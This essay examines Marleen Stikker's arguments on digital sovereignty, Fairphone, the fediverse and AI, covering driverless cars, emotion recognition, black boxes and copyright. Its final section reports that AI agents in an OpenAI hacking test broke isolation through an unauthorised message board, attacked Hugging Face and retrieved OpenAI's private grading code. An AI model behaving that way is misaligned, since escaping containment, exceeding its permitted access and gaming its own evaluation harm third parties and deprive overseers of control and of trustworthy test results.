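Fairphone is the best-known result of this way of working. Waag started it in 2010 with the charity ActionAid as a campaign about the minerals in smartphones, some of which came from Congolese mines where children worked. Bas van Abel, then Waag's creative director, took a phone apart to see what was in it and went on to lead the attempt to make a fairer one. Stikker, Waag's director, had been trying to turn its prototypes into products. Fairphone became a separate company because Waag, as a foundation with a public mission, could not take the commercial risk.

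Owners can open the phone and replace its parts, and Stikker reports that the third model, from 2019, also did well in technical tests. Tracing hundreds of components back through their suppliers was still the largest obstacle. Fairphone sold about 100,000 of the more than a billion phones sold worldwide in 2023. Van Abel never expected to replace the industry and said it would have to take responsibility itself. By the standards of the Public Stack, the phone is strong on materials and repair but weaker on software, because the standard model runs Google's Android. Buyers who want to avoid Google can get one with software from Murena.

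The results of PublicSpaces are harder to count. Dozens of Dutch media, cultural, care and education organisations joined this coalition because their own websites were full of trackers from Facebook and Google. It helps to develop and promote European alternatives but builds no platform of its own. Waag Futurelab calls it "our collective", though Waag is only one of the partners. Waag's 2021 report lists Geert-Jan Bogaerts of the public broadcaster VPRO as a contributor for PublicSpaces.

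Both organisations now put much of their effort into the fediverse, a network of separately run social media sites that exchange posts. Mastodon is the best-known example. Members of one site can follow people on any other, each site moderates its own members, and no central company builds profiles for advertisers. Stikker counted 2.2 million users in 2019. More recently, Laya, in *Beyond X*, put the number at nearly 9 million, after Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter drove some people and institutions away. That is still less than one per cent of the more than one billion daily users Stikker gave for Facebook and Twitter together.

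### Sovereignty for citizens or for industry

On 15 May 2025 Stikker gave Waag's yearly State of the Internet lecture in Amsterdam. According to Waag Futurelab's *The State of the Internet 2025 with Marleen Stikker* (2025), the lecture was about Europe's dependence on American companies whose owners now had access to the White House, and how a decree from Donald Trump or a push of a button by Musk could disrupt Dutch society. Six days later she wrote to the Dutch Senate, in *Big Tech en de weerbaarheid van democratische rechtsstaat* (Big Tech and the resilience of the democratic constitutional state) (Stikker, 2025), that public bodies, universities and companies had moved almost all their operations and information to Big Tech, and that their computers would stop if Trump, Musk or Vice-President JD Vance wanted it.

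This goes further than anyone has shown to be possible. Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, was more careful in her own Senate paper, describing a risk that the dependence would become a means of pressure or even a weapon. Still, the new argument can reach politicians who were indifferent to Stikker's warnings in 2019, which were mostly about companies that wanted people's data. A minister who doesn't object to targeted advertisements may well worry that a foreign president could cut off the ministry's e-mail.

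Stikker asked the Senate to build public values into the EuroStack, a plan for European technology from chips and cables to applications, and to set up a Dutch fund for open technology on the German model. PublicSpaces' *Oproep Weerbaar Digitaal Ecosysteem* (Call for a resilient digital ecosystem, 2025) also called for such a fund that month. Stikker also warned against organisations becoming locked in again, this time by a handful of European giants.

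The European Commission takes a more industrial approach to sovereignty. In February 2025 it announced a 20 billion euro fund for AI gigafactories, very large computing centres where European companies and researchers could train advanced AI models.

Even if all the gigafactories opened on time, the school in the example could still be tied to one supplier, though a European one. Interviewed by Ströbele Romero in *Any dependency is a bad thing*, Michiel Leenaars of NLnet, a Dutch foundation that funds open internet technology, says that companies are honest because their customers can leave, not because they are European. He adds that American companies with data centres in Europe could still be forced to switch off a service. Stikker's kind of sovereignty therefore needs some European industry too, since open software running on an American company's computers is still exposed to that risk.

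Stikker accepts this, and says that Europe has a lot of catching up to do in AI. But she also asks for environmental impact reports on AI and limits on its use of energy and water, and in 2019 she suggested a halt to new data centres. She does not say how much computing power her public alternative would need, so it is hard to tell how many gigafactories she could support.

### Too little money and too few users

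NLnet works with about 15 million euros a year, so the 20 billion euros for the gigafactories would fund it for more than 1,300 years. It has funded more than 1,450 projects in about 80 countries, with grants of between 5,000 and 50,000 euros. Leenaars doesn't want billions, and he thinks most problems need a few experts rather than a huge project. He worries more about whether funding will continue. Stikker had placed much of her hope for public funding in the Next Generation Internet programme, which has ended. Its successor is smaller, and Leenaars sees no new budget for 2027. Projects that depend on EU grants could run out of money and end, as De Digitale Stad did.

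More money would not automatically bring users. Verhagen (2022), in *Het internet, maar sterk verbeterd* (The internet, but much improved), observes that people stay with their apps partly because their friends are there. In her book, Stikker tells readers to move their group chats to Signal, get a ProtonMail address and feel ashamed of using Google, as some people feel ashamed of flying. Geert Lovink, who helped to plan De Digitale Stad and read her manuscript critically, has given up on this approach. Verhagen quotes his "painful conclusion" that all attempts to change things through individual behaviour have failed. Also in 2022, Lovink told the University of Amsterdam that the battle for a network by and for citizens was lost "in spectacular fashion", and that the internet might become impossible to fix.

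He was no more hopeful in June 2026, when Wijhenke (2026) interviewed him for *Geert Lovink blikt terug op ruim twintig jaar netwerkcultuur* (Geert Lovink looks back on more than twenty years of network culture). He says that Fairphone and PublicSpaces cannot compete with Big Tech and wonders whether even the EU is large enough. He adds that his circle was perhaps naive to expect users to get fed up with Facebook and Google, and that younger people are instead more deeply caught up in the platforms.

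Mastodon's numbers support him, but his objection is much weaker for e-mail. Someone who moves from Gmail to ProtonMail can still write to everybody at Gmail, because all providers use the same open standard, whereas someone who leaves Instagram loses touch with the people there. A school or ministry can change its e-mail and document services without persuading other people to switch too. The law can also make other services work more like e-mail. The Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp to connect with rival messaging services that request it, and Leenaars wants the EU to enforce such rules. He is less keen than Stikker on Signal because a single manager could switch it off, as with WhatsApp. The German and French governments already use Matrix, an open standard for secure messaging.

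For social media, Stikker now relies less on individual willpower. In a project called Public Nodes, Waag is working with media companies and libraries on a joint move to the fediverse, so that any users who switch will find something there, though it is not yet known whether they will come.

Lovink says that he and his allies always believed in change from below and never in lobbying Brussels, and that they do not know which will give Europe digital sovereignty. Stikker is trying both, with experiments at Waag and recommendations to the Senate. Public purchasing is the best way to combine them, because a ministry that changes its e-mail supplier gives a small company a paying customer without requiring anyone to leave a platform their friends use.

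## From the internet to AI, 2019 to 2026

*Het internet is stuk* came out three years before ChatGPT, when most readers knew AI from films and chess matches. The edition that Waag offers free online has ten pages on AI. In them, Stikker writes that AI as capable as a person exists only in science fiction, and that existing AI is "statistics on steroids". She says companies nearly always build it as a black box and train it on historical data that the public may not inspect. In her view, people should worry less about whether AI will outsmart them and more about who owns it. She has kept giving that advice, although several of the claims she based it on are now outdated because of advances in AI.

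### "Hollywood AI"

Stikker separates narrow AI, which does one closely defined task such as playing chess or packing groceries in a warehouse, from general AI, which is at least as capable as a person. She takes the phrase about steroids from the American data journalist Meredith Broussard, who calls general AI "Hollywood AI". According to Broussard, narrow AI can give the most likely answer to any question with a numerical answer.

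That no longer describes the leading systems. The same model can now write software, summarise a court case and prove a theorem. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in October 2026. Language models still learn statistically, by predicting which piece of text comes next, so Broussard's phrase fits their training but is a poor guide to what they can do afterwards. Stikker recalls the old bestseller *How to Lie with Statistics* and warns that statistics can be made to point in any direction. A proof cannot be manipulated in this way, and OpenAI also published this one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step and rejects any false one, however plausible it sounds.

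General AI in the full sense still does not exist, but forecasters now estimate when something close to it will arrive. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform even very good professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The median expert said 2050, assuming it happens this century (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The panel answered before the mathematical results of autumn 2026.

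Stikker's definition also requires general AI to be aware of itself, which makes her claim almost impossible to refute. A system could do every office job better than people and still not count as general AI, because nobody knows how to test for self-awareness. She more or less concedes this when she writes that ten scientists from different disciplines would give ten different answers about intelligence. She then discusses flies, trees and the kilo and a half of micro-organisms in the human gut, and concludes that the "i" in AI belongs in firm quotation marks. She may be right, but people whose work a program can do may still lose their jobs.

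### Cars without drivers

Stikker was more specific about self-driving cars, so it is easier to see where she went wrong. She wrote that the cars had not driven enough kilometres to prove they would cause fewer accidents, and that the few public results came from test grounds. In her view, they worked only where everything was under control, and a city that wanted them would have to put sensors in everything. She thought this might be possible in China but hoped it was unthinkable in the Netherlands.

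Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now carries paying passengers in driverless cars through several American cities, which did not have to fill their streets with sensors first. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles of this driving with the record of human drivers in the same places. They found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. Stikker's objection about distance lasted longest for deaths, because American traffic causes roughly one death per 80 million miles and even this study was too short for a comparison.

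The Netherlands has been more cautious. Since July 2019 Dutch law has allowed road tests without a driver in the car, but each test needs a permit and someone who can intervene remotely. In late 2025 the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, was assessing a Tesla system that does most of the driving while the driver remains responsible.

Stikker's best argument still applies to cars of that second type. People who are driving notice changes quickly, she writes, but watching a machine drive is a different skill. Pilots and train drivers are selected and trained for it, and things still go wrong. She doubts that a parent in the middle of a board game could take over within tenths of a second. Her friend Vincent Everts, a technology enthusiast, once sent her a video from his Tesla to show that he could drive it hands-free, and he was later fined for sending messages behind the wheel.

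She also predicted that driverless taxis would put more cars on the road, as Uber had, because people prefer a cheap ride to walking, cycling or taking the tram. Waymo's safety record isn't evidence against this prediction. If anything, a safe taxi with no driver to pay makes the extra traffic more likely.

### Reading emotions from faces

Companies were also selling software that claimed to recognise emotions from faces, voices or heartbeats. Customers used it for marketing, crowd control and selecting job applicants, and Stikker puts the market at nearly four billion dollars. She challenges the software's premise by citing *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a research review by Barrett and colleagues. One person can make the same face in different moods, and the same expression can mean different things in different people and cultures.

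Stikker concludes that there is no basis at all for reading emotions from muscle movements. Barrett and her colleagues drew the milder conclusion that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not reliably enough for anyone to infer the feeling with confidence. A signal this weak may be good enough for choosing an advertisement, but not for refusing someone a job or deciding on a prison sentence, the uses Stikker feared.

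European law has since moved in her direction. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. In most other settings such systems remain legal under stricter rules, so a shop may still use them to infer emotions from its customers' faces. The ban doesn't cover software that guesses an employee's mood from typed messages, because text is not biometric data. The American restrictions on facial recognition that Stikker welcomed have been less durable. California's three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023.

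### Two kinds of black box

Stikker calls AI a black box because companies keep their data and code secret, which she says makes democratic oversight impossible, and because even the researchers who build a system cannot properly explain its decisions. She suspects these researchers are rather pleased about this. She asks why computer scientists would settle for a mystery they made themselves when science spends billions on finding the Higgs particle and understanding black holes. She wonders whether they have invented their own dark matter so that physicists will take them seriously.

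Secrecy is the easier problem. Several companies now publish the weights of their models, the billions of numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough computing power can run, change and study them. The Chinese company Moonshot did so with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. A month later, the model led the open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). But companies usually keep the training data secret, and Stikker complained about that most. One exception is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions released in 2025 along with the means to reconstruct its training data. The AI Act also requires companies to publish a summary of what they trained a general-purpose model on, which is far less than the public access Stikker wanted.

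None of this explains how a trained network reaches an answer. Someone who downloads the weights can see every number in the model and still not know why it refused one request and granted another. Anthropic's researchers have always had full access to their models and made a serious attempt to work this out. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote in December that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that the team was shifting to work that could improve safety within 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools for some of its monitoring, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main protection.

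Stikker was right that nobody could explain these systems, but wrong that this was because scientists had stopped trying. This limits her remedy, since a parliament can order a company to disclose its data but not to provide an explanation that nobody has.

In *Open de black box* (Open the black box), Stikker (2020) admired a huge diagram by the researchers Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler of everything behind Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, from the mines and the wages to the data networks and the rubbish heap. The work now hangs in the Waag. It shows how much labour and material go into a request to turn off the light, without explaining the trained network. A city deciding whether to buy a system may find that kind of information more useful than an account of its mathematics.

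In the same essay, Stikker asks who defines the data. If a database offers only three categories for sexuality, people have to describe themselves in one of those three ways, when twenty categories would let them see themselves differently. Stikker thinks the designer should have to justify such choices. She borrows a question from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, "What are we optimising for?" A buyer can ask any supplier this, even if nobody can explain the network.

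### From companies to the state and back

In January 2021 Stikker became a professor of practice at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, working half a day a week. In the interview that marked the appointment, *AUAS students must be critical about digitalisation* (Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, 2021), she called technology "an extension of power". She wanted students in every subject, including future teachers and controllers, to ask how much power technology companies should have over people's lives.

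Stikker was similarly suspicious of the state in an interview she gave after VU Amsterdam awarded her an honorary doctorate in November 2021. The Dutch government was then funding a large AI research programme through its National Growth Fund. In *Build your own mail server, it's really not rocket science*, published by the university's news site, Ad Valvas, she objected to developing AI for the benefit of "The Netherlands Inc." She said research into AI's legal and social effects was too marginal and should have directed the programme. She also cited the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities falsely accused parents of fraud, and said the authorities had enormous amounts of data while the victims did not even have lawyers. She added that a trade union has no means of building algorithms to analyse shareholders.

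This improves on the book's version of the ownership argument, which was mostly about companies and their profits. The tax authorities did great harm without having shareholders, so if ownership is the problem, transferring AI from a company to a ministry will not solve it.

Stikker also objected to generative AI, which produces text, images and music. In *AI en Big Tech* (AI and Big Tech), from May 2023, she wrote that works of art had themselves become tools (Stikker, 2023). DeviantArt, a platform that artists had set up more than twenty years earlier, asked its members to share digital copies of their work. Developers then used millions of those pictures, without the artists' permission, to train programs such as Stable Diffusion. Stikker expected magazines to replace their photographers with typed instructions and the proceeds to go to Big Tech. She asked whether the state should expropriate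 the companies' data collections and place them under public supervision as an "AI data commons". She wrote that the idea was perhaps radical, but that the impact of AI was radical too.

In a 2025 interview with the Dutch arts journal *Boekman*, "Werk aan de winkel" (Work to be done), Stikker called the use of creative work to train AI the greatest culture theft in human history. Courts have only partly agreed. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books but not build a library of pirated copies, and the company later settled for 1.5 billion dollars. That November a court in Munich found that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics its models had memorised. European law also lets companies analyse works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved the rights. "Theft" is a fair word for the pirated books, but judges are still deciding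 whether much of the other copying was unlawful.

Expropriation would not have helped the artists much either. They complained that nobody had asked them, and moving the pictures from a company to a public body would not change that. Stikker later gave a better example, GPT-NL, a Dutch language model that public institutions are developing. It is meant to use only lawfully obtained data and to pay the copyright holders.

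Stikker told the Dutch Senate on 26 May 2025 that the country had given GPT-NL far too little money and had forgotten to include in the discussion the writers and scientists whose words the model needed. The government had given it 13.5 million euros, a tiny sum compared with what American companies spend. According to the verbatim record, Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een deskundigenbijeenkomst* (2025) (Report of an expert meeting), Stikker had recently spoken at an AI conference where a screen behind her displayed her words in Dutch with a mistake in every sentence. She blamed American software and said that the Dutch had given their language away.

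Control is a stronger reason for a public language model than bad subtitles, which American companies can improve. A school or court that depends on a foreign model has no say over the model's price, its rules or whether it is withdrawn, even if its Dutch is perfect.

At the same hearing, Stikker was clearer than before about who should own AI. She didn't want the state to do everything, and certainly didn't want private companies to decide fundamental questions about AI and data. She said the core should be in the hands of a community, with businesses around it, and pointed to the foundations, associations and trusts that were common in the 1950s. This shifted her emphasis, if not her aim, because the expropriation she had suggested in 2023 would have needed a powerful state.

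More recently, Stikker has spoken about the money and politics around AI. On 30 June, in a radio discussion of a biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, she talked about disinformation, the climate and the flow of investment, according to Waag's *Marleen Stikker talks AI on NPO Radio 1*. After the Dutch elections of 2025, she, Roel Dobbe and Daniel Mügge wrote a piece for the negotiators forming a new government. They opposed a narrow focus on AI and argued that the AI economy must serve society, according to Waag's *Verkeerd verbonden* (Wrongly connected). In April 2026 she returned to her older theme of open and sovereign infrastructure in a conversation for the Institute for Accountability in the Digital Age (I4ADA, *Marleen Stikker*, 2026).

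### When AI does what its owner did not want

Stikker has consistently dismissed the fear that AI will lead a life of its own. In the book she wrote that AI doesn't pay its own energy bill. When the public broadcaster HUMAN raised the worry that this might soon happen, for *Het is tijd om van onze techno-angst af te komen* (It is time to get over our fear of technology, 2023), she answered "Nonsense". She told Boekman that AI has no motives of its own, but that its owners and investors seek profit and power, so they are the ones to watch.

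Safety researchers do not dispute that someone funds AI, but they object that it may not do what its owner wants. Stephen Hawking and others made this point in a 2014 letter, which a book from the Dutch publisher Prometheus uses as its motto. They wrote that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all.

That question became immediate in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored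 the test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers and retrieved its private grading code.

Whether "want" is the right word for a program is debatable. METR's findings do not depend on the agents being conscious, and Stikker may be right that talk of consciousness distracts people. But the owner's desire for profit does not explain why the software broke into the owner's computers. Predicting behaviour like this requires studying the agents and how OpenAI trained and tested them, rather than who owns the company.

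A good reply on Stikker's behalf is that OpenAI built the agents, gave them a hacking test and decided what would keep them isolated. California sued the company in November on much the same ground. According to the *Los Angeles Times* report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state does not have to show that OpenAI wanted the attack. Owners of dangerous dogs and leaking factories are usually responsible for harm they did not intend, and it would be odd to treat owners of AI differently.

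The reply works for the question of who should answer for the damage, but Stikker also uses the ownership argument to claim that whether AI will be smarter than people is not the question at all. If an owner can lose control of a system, its abilities do matter, because a more capable system can do more damage before anyone stops it. Better owners would not remove this risk. A foundation with excellent motives could run AI agents for Dutch schools and town halls and still find that the agents had got into pupils' records.

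Stikker proposed to the Senate that every ministry's plan for software, data or AI should have to pass a strict test, much as spending plans must pass the Ministry of Finance. The test would assess whether the country keeps its strategic autonomy, whether the system works with other systems, whether it protects privacy by design, and how much energy and water it uses. She didn't include the problem of systems that ignore their instructions, but the test could also cover what happens in that case and who can switch the system off.
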